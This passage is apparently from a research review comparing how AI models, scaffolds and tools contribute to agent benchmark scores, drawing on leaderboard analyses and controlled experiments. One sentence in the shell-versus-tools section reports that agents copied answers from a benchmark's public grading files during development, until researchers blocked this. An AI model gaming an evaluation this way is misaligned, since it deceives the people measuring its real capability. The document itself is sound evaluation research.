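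Most leaderboard entries aren't part of such a square. On SWE-bench Verified, 93 of 111 models appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of 65 scaffolds run only one model. For those entries, the split between model and scaffold depends mostly on the method's statistical assumptions. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on a crossed core, which he found by repeatedly removing every run whose model had only one scaffold or whose scaffold had only one model, until no such runs remained.

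| Data | Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, crossed core | 35 | 81% (54 to 93) | 14% (2 to 39) | 5% (2 to 14) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88% (82 to 93) | 8% (4 to 14) | 4% (2 to 6) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, crossed core | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The brackets contain 95 percent intervals. In the SWE-bench core, the interval for the scaffold's share includes the 38 percent estimated from all runs, so we can't determine from SWE-bench alone how much scaffolds matter. Terminal-Bench is better evidence because more than half of its models appear in at least two scaffolds, most agents made five attempts at each task, and the shares hardly change between all runs and the core.

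Bulut then tested whether the equation needs the pair term. Removing it worsened the fit on both benchmarks by far more than chance could explain, so the two abilities are not strictly additive. The departure from additivity is modest, though. The standard deviation of the pair term is 0.54 on SWE-bench and 0.31 on Terminal-Bench. A pairing one standard deviation better than average would raise a 50 percent chance of success to 63 percent on SWE-bench and 58 percent on Terminal-Bench.

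The clearest example is the scaffold made by the software company EPAM. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 53 percent of the tasks in it, more than in any other scaffold in the SWE-bench core. GPT-4o solved only 26 percent in it, compared with 38 to 39 percent in Agentless and AutoCodeRover, so a team that chose among these three scaffolds by Claude's results would have picked the worst one for GPT-4o.

But the pair term also includes luck and unrecorded changes to the scaffold. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) lists three submissions that combined EPAM's scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks, so the 53 percent is an average of very different results. If EPAM tested GPT-4o with an early version of the scaffold, some of the apparent mismatch may reflect later improvements to it. Errors in the data can also inflate the pair term. Bulut excluded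 two runs with corrupted results; including them would have made the pair variance more than five times as large.

In practice, a buyer who knows only an agent's model can predict its score almost as well as one who also knows the scaffold. Bulut predicted the scores of 36 SWE-bench runs whose model and scaffold had each appeared before, but never together. An equation using both model and scaffold was off by 7.4 points on average, while averaging the same model's other runs was off by 7.2. On Terminal-Bench the errors were 4.1 and 4.9 points, so including the scaffold helped only a little.

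### Larger scaffold effects in other studies

Liu and colleagues analysed an earlier version of the same SWE-bench leaderboard and emphasised the scaffold's effect instead. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in nine scaffolds and solved between 33.6 and 63.4 percent of the tasks, a range of 29.8 points. The scores of the top thirty agents spanned only 8.8 points. For models tested in at least two scaffolds, the median range between scaffolds was 15.6 points. For scaffolds tested with at least two models, the median range between models was 12.0 points.

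They also looked for interactions by comparing two scaffolds across two models at a time. Six of the nine comparisons were significant after a correction for multiple testing. EPAM's scaffold beat the SWE-agent scaffold by 95 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but by only 51 with Claude Sonnet 4. Some of that difference may come from the percentage scale, because a stronger model has fewer failures left to fix. But the scale cannot explain why EPAM's scaffold beat Agentless with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and lost to it with GPT-4o. The tests account for chance in which tasks were chosen but not for differences between repeated runs, so they probably overstate how certain the interactions are.

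An additive formula fit the average scores with an R² of 0.989, where 1 is a perfect fit. But the formula had 16 adjustable numbers to describe 20 scores, so even random scores would give an R² of about 0.79.

Another weakness of leaderboard studies is that developers choose their models and scaffolds together. If a skilled team picks a strong model and also builds a good scaffold, the analysis can't fully separate the model's effect from the team's effort. Controlled experiments avoid this because the researchers run every model in every scaffold themselves.

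In *MASEval*, Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026) tested three models in three frameworks (software for building agents) on six sets of tasks, including travel arrangements, mortgages, bargaining and resistance to attacks. The gap between the best and worst model in the same framework averaged 14.2 points, and the gap between the best and worst framework for the same model averaged 12.4 points. On travel tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 achieved 90.4 percent of its goals in smolagents and 59.5 percent in LlamaIndex.

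GPT-5-mini did badly in the smolagents framework because smolagents forces the model to use a tool at every step, and GPT-5-mini responded by asking the simulated user one question after another. When it reached the limit of five questions, it misread the error message and repeated the failed request up to 23 times. Other models in smolagents didn't do this, and neither did GPT-5-mini in the other frameworks, so the failure came from the interaction between the model and the framework.

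In the published *MASEval* scores, the choice of model accounts for about 41 percent of the variance within a set of tasks, the choice of framework for 26 percent, and the particular pairing of the two for 32 percent, averaged over the six sets. The pairing share includes chance variation, because each combination has only one score. A three-by-three table of random numbers would, on average, give 25 percent to models, 25 percent to frameworks and 50 percent to pairings. The data show that the model's share was much smaller than on Terminal-Bench, but they don't establish the exact division.

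*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds using five models and 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks for general assistants. Starace fixed the hypotheses before collecting any data. The first scaffold, ReAct, is a basic loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. The second divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third has the model write a complete plan before it acts. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56 percent with ReAct and 84 percent with the planner, actor and rater.

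Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold shrank from 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest of the three models gained as much from a good scaffold as the weakest. The score of GPT-5.5, from a different developer, varied by only 6 points across scaffolds on the harder questions.

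The 28-point gap excludes attempts that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's service, and it falls to 14 points if those attempts count as wrong answers. The tools also differed, since ReAct had a web browser while the other two scaffolds had web search and a text editor. For Opus, those two scaffolds had almost the same estimated advantage over ReAct (1.20 and 1.29 in log-odds), so the tools may have mattered more than the planning. But planning can also matter by itself. On the easier questions, Haiku solved only 23 percent when it had to plan everything first, well below its score in either of the other scaffolds.

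*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) gives the best controlled estimate outside coding. It tested five openly available models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for 8,025 runs. The tasks included calculating clinical risk scores, finding facts in long patient histories and resolving insurance denials. The harness and its interaction with the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variance. No harness was best throughout. Harnesses usually differed more in how often they produced an answer than in how good the answers were, which suggests that much of a harness's benefit comes from keeping the model from stopping too early or losing track of the task.

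*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) found a much smaller effect. The study ran three models in two scaffolds on tasks from eight scientific domains, such as simulating molecules and identifying unknown ions. The scaffold accounted for 1.5 percent of the variance that the study's statistical model explained. The paper contrasts this with 41.4 percent for the model, but that figure is the share for the model's reasoning ability, measured with separate questions in each domain, and not for one overall ability. One scaffold was ReAct and the other differed from it mainly in the format of the model's tool requests, so a large effect would have been surprising.

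### How much of the effect is noise?

Small experiments can easily exaggerate the importance of scaffolds. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a test of three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks. Switching scaffolds changed a single model's score by at most 4 tasks. But when the researchers reran one model-scaffold combination unchanged, its score changed by 2 tasks.

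*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), a larger comparison, found little difference between three coding harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and Mini-SWE-Agent) across seven models. On the harder set of tasks, each harness was best for two models, and two harnesses tied on the seventh. Chance would produce much the same pattern if the harnesses were equally good. On the larger set, which included four of the models, eight of the twelve pairwise differences between harnesses were reliably smaller than 5 points. The average difference between Claude Code and Mini-SWE-Agent, the systems from the first section with 43 tools and one tool, was no more than about 2 points when they ran the same models. The 42 additional tools therefore barely increased a strong model's success on coding tasks.

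The GPT-5-mini case shows that some reversals are not noise. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compares 66 combinations of model and harness and reports that the ranking of models and the best harness both change from one setting to another, though some pairings do well repeatedly. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the harness can reverse the order of models on a single benchmark. A model does not always do best in its developer's own harness. In the data of Ge and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 did better on Terminal-Bench in at least four other scaffolds than in Claude Code.

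### Why the estimates differ so much

A scaffold share of 8 percent and a gap of 30 points can both be correct, because the share describes typical differences among all agents, while the gap compares the best and worst scaffolds for one model. On Terminal-Bench, the scaffold and pair variances are 0.22 and 0.10, so the standard deviation across scaffolds for a given model is √0.32 = 0.57. With nine scaffolds, the best and worst will on average be three standard deviations apart, or 1.7 in log-odds. On a task that the model solves half the time on average, its chance of success would be about 30 percent in the worst scaffold and 70 percent in the best. The gap over a whole benchmark would be smaller, since no scaffold makes much difference to tasks that are very easy or nearly impossible. A 30-point range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is therefore about what we would expect even with a small scaffold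 share.

The choice of models matters even more. Suppose that scaffold ability has a standard deviation of 0.5 and that there are no pair effects. In a population of old and new models, large and small, model ability might have a standard deviation of 1.5. The model's share is then

1.5² / (1.5² + 0.5²) = 2.25 / 2.50 = 90 percent

Now suppose a researcher studies only models of similar strength, with a standard deviation of 0.5:

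0.5² / (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.25 / 0.50 = 50 percent

The two cases differ only in how much the models vary in ability. In both, a scaffold one standard deviation better than average raises a 50 percent chance of success to 62 percent. The first case is close to the real Terminal-Bench data, where the standard deviations are 1.55 for models and 0.47 for scaffolds.

This range restriction explains much of the disagreement. Emde and colleagues chose three inexpensive models of the same class and expected a comparison across classes to show larger model effects. Ríos-García and colleagues compared models of very different strength in nearly identical scaffolds. *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, compares similar models in scaffolds that differ more. Moving one model, HY4, to another scaffold raised its score by 11.0 points, while replacing other models with HY4 in the same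 scaffold raised scores by only 5.1 and 6.0 points.

The difference between Bulut's two SWE-bench results is also partly due to how widely the models ranged in ability. Scaffold variance was somewhat lower in the crossed core than across all runs (0.85 versus 1.19), but model variance was about three times as high (5.11 versus 1.66). If model variance in the core had been 1.66, the models' share would have been 59 percent instead of 81. Some of the increase in model variance may come from better separation of models and scaffolds, but the total variance in ability was also twice as high in the core, and that total doesn't depend on how the analysis divides it between models and scaffolds.

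The problem is extreme among the leading SWE-bench agents. Liu and colleagues calculated how consistently the benchmark's tasks distinguish between agents, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The figure is 0.994 for all 134 agents, 0.722 for the top twenty and 0.475 for the top ten. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only 164 of the 500 tasks distinguished between them.

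How much the scaffold matters therefore depends on the decision. Someone comparing this year's models with those of three years ago can mostly ignore it, but in a choice among today's leading models, the scaffold probably matters about as much as the model, so it makes sense to test the two together.

### Does a large model share mean a general ability?

Differences between models can account for most of the variance in benchmark scores without reflecting an ability that extends beyond the benchmark. Both of Bulut's benchmarks consist of computer work, and most of the tasks involve code. If one developer trained its models heavily on programming and another did not, the model's share of the variance would be large on both benchmarks, even if the first developer's models were no better at anything else.

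Researchers need to test the same models on many kinds of task to find out how much of a model's advantage carries over from one to another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks, including web navigation, customer service, scientific programming and software repair. It estimated reliability, the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between agents or models. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but for ranking the models themselves it ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, depending on the benchmark.

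Most of the uncertainty in the model rankings comes from having so few scaffolds. Nine of the benchmarks come from one public leaderboard, and each of the nine has only two or three scaffolds. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would therefore raise the reliability of the rankings by no more than about 0.10.

For those nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues also divided each model's advantage into a part that persists across benchmarks and a part specific to one benchmark. They project that ranking models on their persistent ability would have a reliability of about 0.44 using a single benchmark, and about 0.75 using the same number of tasks drawn from all nine.

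These two figures are enough for a rough estimate of how general the models' abilities are. Set the variance of persistent ability to 1. The remaining variance is then 1/0.44 − 1 = 1.27 with one benchmark and 1/0.75 − 1 = 0.33 with nine. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks reduces only the benchmark-specific part, which falls to a ninth of its size. That part must therefore be about

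(1.27 − 0.33) × 9/8 = 1.06

So models' benchmark-specific advantages vary about as much as the ability they carry across benchmarks. This estimate is crude because it uses rounded projections and counts model-scaffold pairings that work on only one benchmark as benchmark-specific advantages. It fits the intermediate hypothesis, a general core with narrower skills on top, better than either extreme.

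Ríos-García and colleagues found similar unevenness within science. Their three models differed in reasoning ability by more than five standard units on identifying ions, but differed in knowledge by only 0.6 on predicting the properties of materials. Two of the three had almost none of the knowledge needed to plan chemical syntheses. A single model term would average over these differences.

The scaffold share is also a limited measure of tool breadth. If the toolbox agent took SWE-bench, it would use its software repair tool, and its tools for chemistry, contracts and travel would have no effect on the result. A variance partition on one benchmark can therefore detect the benefit of at most the few tools its tasks require. Nearly all coding scaffolds also provide a shell, as do the harnesses that Shi and colleagues compared, so the estimated scaffold share of 5 to 14 percent in the crossed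 data applies to agents that already have good general-purpose tools.

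## What happens when tools are added, removed or pooled?

Experiments that change an agent's tools but keep its model fixed test the competing hypotheses more directly than leaderboards do. The hypotheses differ on whether an agent can replace a missing tool and on what a new tool does. If tool breadth explains success, a new tool should raise scores only in its own domain, and the gains from tools for different domains should be additive. If agents have integrated competence, they should choose well from a large pool of tools and use some of them outside the domains they were built for.

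Neither hypothesis predicts that adding tools will make an agent perform worse. If an agent gets worse at booking trips after it is given chemistry tools, it probably has trouble choosing the right tool, and choosing tools is part of integrated competence.

### Every domain's tools at once

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of loss with the General AgentBench benchmark, which contains 496 long tasks from seven existing benchmarks of search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Ten models first did each task with only the tools for that task's domain. They then did the same tasks with every domain's tools in one list, and had to work out what kind of task they faced.

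All ten models had lower average scores with the pooled tools. Six lost between 16 and 31 percent, three lost about 10 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 7.0 percent. Pooling cut GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 12.5 points (60.9 against 48.4) to about two. The losses were also uneven within models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's coding scores did not change, while its reasoning score fell from 61.3 to 24.0.

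Models that did well with the right tools also tended to do well with all of them (the ten models' published averages in the two settings correlate at 0.83). But a model's score with the right tools hardly predicts what share of that score it loses when the tools are pooled (a correlation of 0.18), so coping with a large pool may be partly a separate skill. With only ten models, the true value of this second correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7. Pooling also lengthened the prompt and replaced each domain's instructions with a common policy, so some of the loss may not come from choosing the wrong tool.

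Some models got better at searching the web when given the pooled tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 16.2 to 23.1 percent on BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, and from 45.0 to 56.9 percent on WebVoyager, a test of website use. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved on both, while Qwen3-Next and DeepSeek R1 improved only on WebVoyager. Li and colleagues traced the gains to tools from other domains. In one task, an agent with ordinary web search needed six rounds to find a particular language model and retrieved little information about it. With the pooled tools, the agent found a tool for searching Hugging Face's model library, and a second tool then returned the model's full technical details.

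Integrated competence predicts this result and tool breadth does not, because the gain appeared outside the tool's own domain. But the evidence is limited. The gain on WebVoyager was about eight of 65 tasks, and many of the borrowed tools covered the same topics as the search tasks. A tool that searches a model library, for example, is still a search tool even if it came from a different benchmark. The agents recognised a useful tool without being told it was relevant, which is a smaller achievement than finding a new use for it.

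These are models from 2025, and newer ones seem less easily distracted. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) replaced unrelated distractors with look-alikes of the right tools and found no change in the accuracy of five models. In their main evaluation of 24 models, an agent called the right tool on the wrong server in only 0.2 percent of runs. However, *ComplexMCP* (2026) reports that several models, including GPT-4o, still succeed less often as irrelevant tools are added.

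The size of the pool may still matter. When Kamiński and colleagues gave one model, MiniMax-M3, all 1,168 tools in their catalogue instead of about eight, its success rate fell from 44 to 36 percent. This relative loss of 18 percent is similar to the losses in 2025, but with 150 tasks the drop could be due to chance.

Four models scored 16 to 23 points lower when a search program picked eight tools for each task, mainly because the eight included every necessary tool for only 48 percent of the tasks. Each model lost between 42 and 45 percent of its score, as if the program had made the same tasks impossible for all of them. The gap between the best and worst model shrank from 16.7 points to 9.3, so missing tools can hide much of the difference between a strong model and a weak one.

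### When a tool is missing

One removal experiment suggests that some agents barely need their tools. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied two agents that answer questions about images, Thyme and DeepEyesV2. Both can write code to crop or enlarge an image or do a calculation. The paper compared each agent with the same model told not to write code, and with a third model trained on similar questions but never on tool calls.

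Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2 percent were also solved in at least one of the two settings without them. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0 percent. In one example, an agent wrote code to find out what a glove in a photograph was made of, but the code only reloaded the same photograph.

The two figures favor the settings without tools, because a problem counts if either setting solved it. A stricter comparison uses only the same model without its tools, on the questions where the agent had chosen to call one. Without tools, DeepEyesV2 still correctly answered 85 percent of the questions it had got right with them, and Thyme 94 percent. Guo and colleagues also found that, across all the questions where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, its tools corrected a wrong answer on 9.3 percent and turned a right answer wrong on 9.4 percent, so they made almost no difference overall.

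Thyme's mathematics results are an exception. On the 123 mathematics questions where it used a tool, the tool corrected about 27 answers and introduced errors in about four. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because code can do arithmetic that a small model gets wrong.

This finding probably won't hold for most agent work. In a question about a photograph, all the evidence is already in the model's input, and cropping only presents it differently. But an agent can't change a customer's booking through reasoning alone. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) removed tools that every successful run of a task had used, and found that in about 93 to 96 percent of cases the task could not be done with the remaining tools. This range is close to the earlier one only by coincidence, and it doesn't describe tools in general, because the study deliberately removed the ones that looked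 indispensable.

Results from specialised work lie between these extremes. In *How Do Tool-Augmented LLM Agents Perform on Real-World Energy Analytics Tasks?* (2026), every model did better with tools made for the energy industry, and some were twice as accurate. The comparison used 30 of the harder tasks, where such tools probably help most. *ToolRosella* (2026) turned scientific software into tools for agents and found gains in all six domains it tested, especially where the agents' earlier tools had been weak or absent. Tool breadth predicts this pattern, because the gains depend on what was missing in each domain. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) reports that on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, added tools raised GPT-5-mini's success rate by 19.6 points to 38.9 percent, slightly above the 36.5 percent that the larger GPT-5 reached without them.

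Removing a tool tests integrated competence only if another tool can do the same job. In tests by Kamiński and colleagues, agents passed only one of 1,905 attempts at tasks for which the search program had left out a necessary tool. Almost no improvised solution could have succeeded, because the benchmark replays recorded responses from each tool and returns an error when an agent tries a route nobody had recorded. The low pass rate is therefore weak evidence that the agents can't improvise.

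*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) provides a better test because it breaks one tool and leaves a valid substitute available. Gemini 3 Pro and a large Qwen model switched to the substitute more than 77 percent of the time, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so less than 45 percent of the time. GPT-4o often used an unsuitable tool instead, and Gemini 2.5 Flash often repeated the failed call. All the models had the same substitutes, so the difference comes from the models. The results also suggest that models have become better at replacing a broken tool, though four models are too few to establish a trend.

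How well a model can substitute other tools for missing ones may depend on the pool. In *ToolMATH* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, an older model, solved 87 percent of three-step problems when it had the right tools and ten irrelevant ones, and 69 percent when it had only the ten irrelevant ones. With 50 irrelevant tools and none of the right ones, it solved 77 percent. The larger pool may have contained more tools that happened to be usable, in which case the extra tools helped for the same reason that they sometimes distract.

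### One shell in place of sixty tools

The most informative recent experiment gave strong models a general-purpose tool, a set of specialised ones, or both. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on two benchmarks of office work. The Agent Company has 174 tasks set in a simulated software firm with chat, file storage and project records. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The general tool was Bash, a common shell. The specialised tools were 60 functions for The Agent Company, such as reading a spreadsheet or sending a chat message, and 20 for APEX-Agents.

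| Tools | The Agent Company: Opus 4.8 | The Agent Company: GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents: Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised tools only | 44.9 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 39.8 |
| Shell only | 69.4 | 67.1 | 48.5 | 44.6 |
| Both | 67.2 | 66.3 | 47.2 | 45.5 |

Adding the 60 specialised tools to the shell changed the average score by −0.6 points, with a 95 percent interval from −3.0 to 1.9. On APEX-Agents the change was −0.2 points, with almost the same interval. If the gains from individual tools added up, 60 tools should have produced a visible improvement. Removing the shell and keeping the specialised tools lowered the score by 24.1 points on the first benchmark and 5.9 on the second.

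In another condition, Mak and colleagues gave the agents a shell and a folder in which they could save programs for later tasks. The agents wrote their own versions of many of the specialised tools they lacked. On The Agent Company, they called one program for the file store 122 times and one for the chat service 69 times. On APEX-Agents, they used a general text-extraction program 254 times, although none of the specialised tools had done exactly that job. The agents reused between 44 and 100 percent of the saved programs in later tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. Saving the programs didn't raise the scores, probably because a strong model can rewrite one whenever it needs it.

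This is the best evidence so far that a strong model can make up for missing narrow tools. But much of the shell's advantage may have come from its wider access, rather than from the models using it cleverly. The researchers built the 60 tools themselves, and those tools did not reach everything the shell could. When agents could write programs that called the specialised tools but could not use a shell, their scores stayed much closer to those with the specialised tools alone (3.5 points higher on one benchmark and 1.5 lower on the other). During development, the shell's wider access also let agents copy answers from the benchmark's public grading files, but the researchers blocked this before the reported runs.

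Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, removed the difference in access by giving three models six sets of tools that could all do roughly the same things. One set had only a shell, and others added simple commands for viewing and editing files, a search tool that accepts ordinary language, or a notepad. They ran each combination of model and tool set ten times on each of 65 software faults, for 11,700 runs in total. Each model repaired a similar share of the faults with every set.

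Agents needed 41.6 percent fewer steps when they could write Python programs instead of separate commands. The same tool can also help a weak model more than a strong one. The simple file commands made the weakest model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, more reliable. Its chance of repairing the same fault in all nine attempts rose from 2.0 to 9.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose only from 25.2 to 28.3 percent. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to fewer malformed commands and broken edits, which strong models make less often anyway.

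### When tools work in combination

Adding or removing one tool at a time can mislead, because a tool's value may depend on which others are present. A factorial experiment avoids this by testing every combination. Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, ran one with three tools, giving eight combinations. An agent running on GPT-5.2 translated 400 theorems from mathematics textbooks into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The three tools were feedback from Lean's compiler, a search tool for definitions, and first drafts from a smaller model trained for this kind of translation.

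| | No search, no drafts | Drafts | Search | Search and drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without compiler feedback | 19.75% | 24.50% | 33.00% | 36.00% |
| With compiler feedback | 61.25% | 58.75% | 62.00% | 60.50% |

Each score is the percentage of theorems that the agent translated faithfully. A tool's main effect is the average score with it minus the average score without it, over all settings of the other tools. The average is 60.6 percent with compiler feedback and 28.3 percent without it, so the main effect is 32.3 points. The main effect is 6.8 points for search and only 0.9 for drafts.

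An interaction measures how much one tool changes the value of another. Search raised the score by an average of 12.4 points without compiler feedback but by only 1.2 points with it, so the interaction is about −11.1 points. Drafts raised the score by 3.9 points without feedback but lowered it by 2.0 points with feedback, an interaction of −5.9 points. If the three tools' individual gains had added up, the agent with all three would have scored 79 percent. It scored 60.5 percent, slightly less than with compiler feedback alone.

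The tools evidently substituted for one another. When the agent had search as well as feedback, it called the compiler about 30 percent less often, because it could look up a definition instead of learning from an error message. The tools overlapped partly because both used the same installation of Lean. Zhang and colleagues think drafts sometimes did harm by committing the agent to a poor first version.

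The compiler's large effect still fits the tool-breadth hypothesis. With all three tools, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by 37 to 41 points, to between 60 and 66 percent. These gains were several times larger than the gap between the models without tools, which was under 10 points. However, all three models were strong, and a much weaker one might not have understood the compiler's error messages.

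*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection, which asks the model to evaluate its own work after each step. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.233 with tool use alone, on a scale from 0 to 1. With all five components it scored 0.177, which is 24 percent lower. These scores are averages over ten repetitions, and chance would rarely produce such a difference.

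The best combination depended on the task. On GSM8K, the school arithmetic test, the same model solved 22 percent of problems with tool use alone, 43 percent with tool use, structured reasoning and reflection, and 24 percent with all five components. Planning was the most harmful component on both tests. On HotpotQA, adding planning to a randomly chosen set of other components lowered the score by 0.029 on average, while adding tool use raised the score by 0.177.

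Liu concludes that the components' effects are mainly additive, because a formula with one fixed effect for each component explains 91.6 percent of the variance among the 32 scores. But tool use alone accounts for about 86 percent, partly because only the combinations with tool use included the standard way to submit an answer, so many of the others scored close to zero. The other four components explain less than half of the remaining variance, so the study is poor evidence that their effects are additive.

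Some components clearly interacted. Over the ten repetitions, adding structured reasoning to tool use lowered the score by 0.018, and adding reflection lowered it by 0.040. Adding both lowered it by only 0.013, although the separate losses add up to 0.058. A developer who tested one component at a time would have rejected both, but would have overestimated how much they lower the score together.

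Interference was weaker in stronger models. With Llama 3.1 70B, the best combination of components beat the full set of five by 19 percent, although that comparison came from one repetition and was not statistically significant. With Claude Haiku 4.5, tool use alone scored 0.396 and all five components scored 0.398. Stronger models seem better able to ignore unnecessary components, much as newer models were less distracted by irrelevant tools.

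### One agent in unlike environments

An agent with integrated competence should also work in a new environment without being redesigned. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tested one agent, with the same code, prompts and general-purpose tools, in ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules the player has to discover; AGI Maze, a set of labyrinths with keys, rivers and pits; and Terminal-Bench. With GPT-5.6-sol at its highest reasoning setting, the agent scored about 90 percent on the games, 69 to 72 percent on single labyrinths, and 85 to 87 percent on Terminal-Bench. The scoring scales differ, and the first two also reward solving a task in few moves.

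Rodionov then changed one instruction, telling the agent to stop and report whenever it was unsure instead of working until it had finished. A simple program, not a person, answered the reports by reminding the agent of its goal and telling it to continue. The change raised the average score on the games by 1.4 to 7.3 points, depending on the model and reasoning setting, and improved the labyrinth score in seven of eight comparisons. On Terminal-Bench, scores changed little, rising in some cases and falling in others.

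The instruction was developed on the games and also helped in the labyrinths, so its benefit transferred between domains. It is a general working habit rather than a tool for any one domain. But the agent also used more computation in both environments, and Rodionov could not separate the effect of better habits from the effect of working longer.

A scaffold designed for the games still did better. It organised the agent's records by level and attempt, required a written description of how each game worked, and restarted lost games automatically. None of this gave the agent new facts about the games, and the general agent had the tools to do the same itself. The specialised scaffold led by 18.3 points with GPT-5.5 at the lower setting and by 6.9 points with GPT-5.6-sol at the highest.

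The general agent had reached 91 percent by the second case, so the specialised scaffold's lead could not have exceeded 9 points. The scaffold eliminated about 28 percent of the general agent's shortfall from a perfect score in the first case and 76 percent in the second. The smaller lead therefore doesn't necessarily mean that better models are making specialised scaffolds unnecessary.

Adding automatic restarts alone closed between about a third and three-fifths of the general agent's gap to the specialised scaffold. The agent had already been told to restart after losing and otherwise avoid it, but it did better when a program made the decision. Practice did not reliably help either. Practising on seven labyrinths lowered GPT-5.5's later scores and had mixed effects on GPT-5.6-sol at its highest setting. Even a strong agent may fail to use what it knows, which limits how integrated its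 competence is.

### Which results fit which hypothesis

These experiments conflict less than they appear to, because tools serve two different purposes. Some give an agent access to something outside the model, such as a customer database, a compiler or current information on the web. General ability cannot replace these tools if nothing else provides the same access. Other tools only do work that the model could do itself, such as cropping an image, drafting a translation or combining several shell commands, so strong models gain little from them.

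The large gains from access to tools fit the tool-breadth hypothesis, as do the gains that *ToolRosella* found where earlier tools were missing. The hypothesis explains three other results less well: adding 60 office tools to a shell brought no gain, agents wrote their own substitutes for tools, and tools from other domains improved search. These three results favour integrated competence, as do the replacement of broken tools and the transfer of a working habit from games to labyrinths.

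Several findings fit both hypotheses. Xu and colleagues gave every agent roughly the same abilities, so neither hypothesis predicts much difference in success. The negative interactions in the Lean study also fit both, because a second tool for the same domain need not add to an agent's tool breadth. The image study mainly shows that two small models called tools they didn't need.

The experiments favour a general core of capability, though what a system can do with it depends on the tools it can access. They also support the suspicion that the extended equation from the first section is too simple, because a tool's value depends on the model and on the other tools available. A specialised tool that adds nothing when Claude Opus 4.8 has a shell might be the only way the toolbox agent's weak model can do the same job. None of the office experiments included a model that weak.

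## Which tests could tell integrated competence from tool breadth?

A better experiment would change the tools of both weak and strong models and measure the effect in every domain, including those the new tools don't serve. A narrow tool should help in only one domain, while an increase in general ability should raise scores most on the tests that depend on it most. Factor analysis can check for this pattern only if the analyst keeps the average scores, which a correlation table leaves out.

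### Do the gains follow the loadings?

The one-factor equation needs one more term for this purpose:

x_j = τ_j + λ_j g + e_j

The intercept τ_j is the expected score on test *j* for an agent whose general ability is zero, which is usually set as the average. Suppose the same models take a battery of tests twice, first without tools and then with them. If the loadings stay the same, the average gain on test *j* is

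gain_j = (change in τ_j) + λ_j × (change in g)

Measurement invariance means that a test relates to the underlying ability in the same way in both settings, with the same loading and intercept. The strictest version also requires the same amount of unexplained variance. If measurement invariance holds, the first term is zero and the gains must be proportional to the loadings.

The four tests from the first section had loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The table compares the gains from a rise of 0.5 in general ability with the gains from a new search tool that helps only with web research. Gains are in standard deviations of the scores without tools.

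| Test | Loading | Gain from general ability | Gain from the search tool | Gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Data analysis | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Web research | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 1.25 |
| Travel booking | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

An analyst who assumed that the intercepts had not changed would mistake the search tool's effect for a gain in general ability. The best-fitting change in g is the sum of each loading times the corresponding gain, divided by the sum of the squared loadings, which is 0.63 / 2.30 = 0.27. A rise that large should have raised the software repair score by 0.25, but the score didn't improve.

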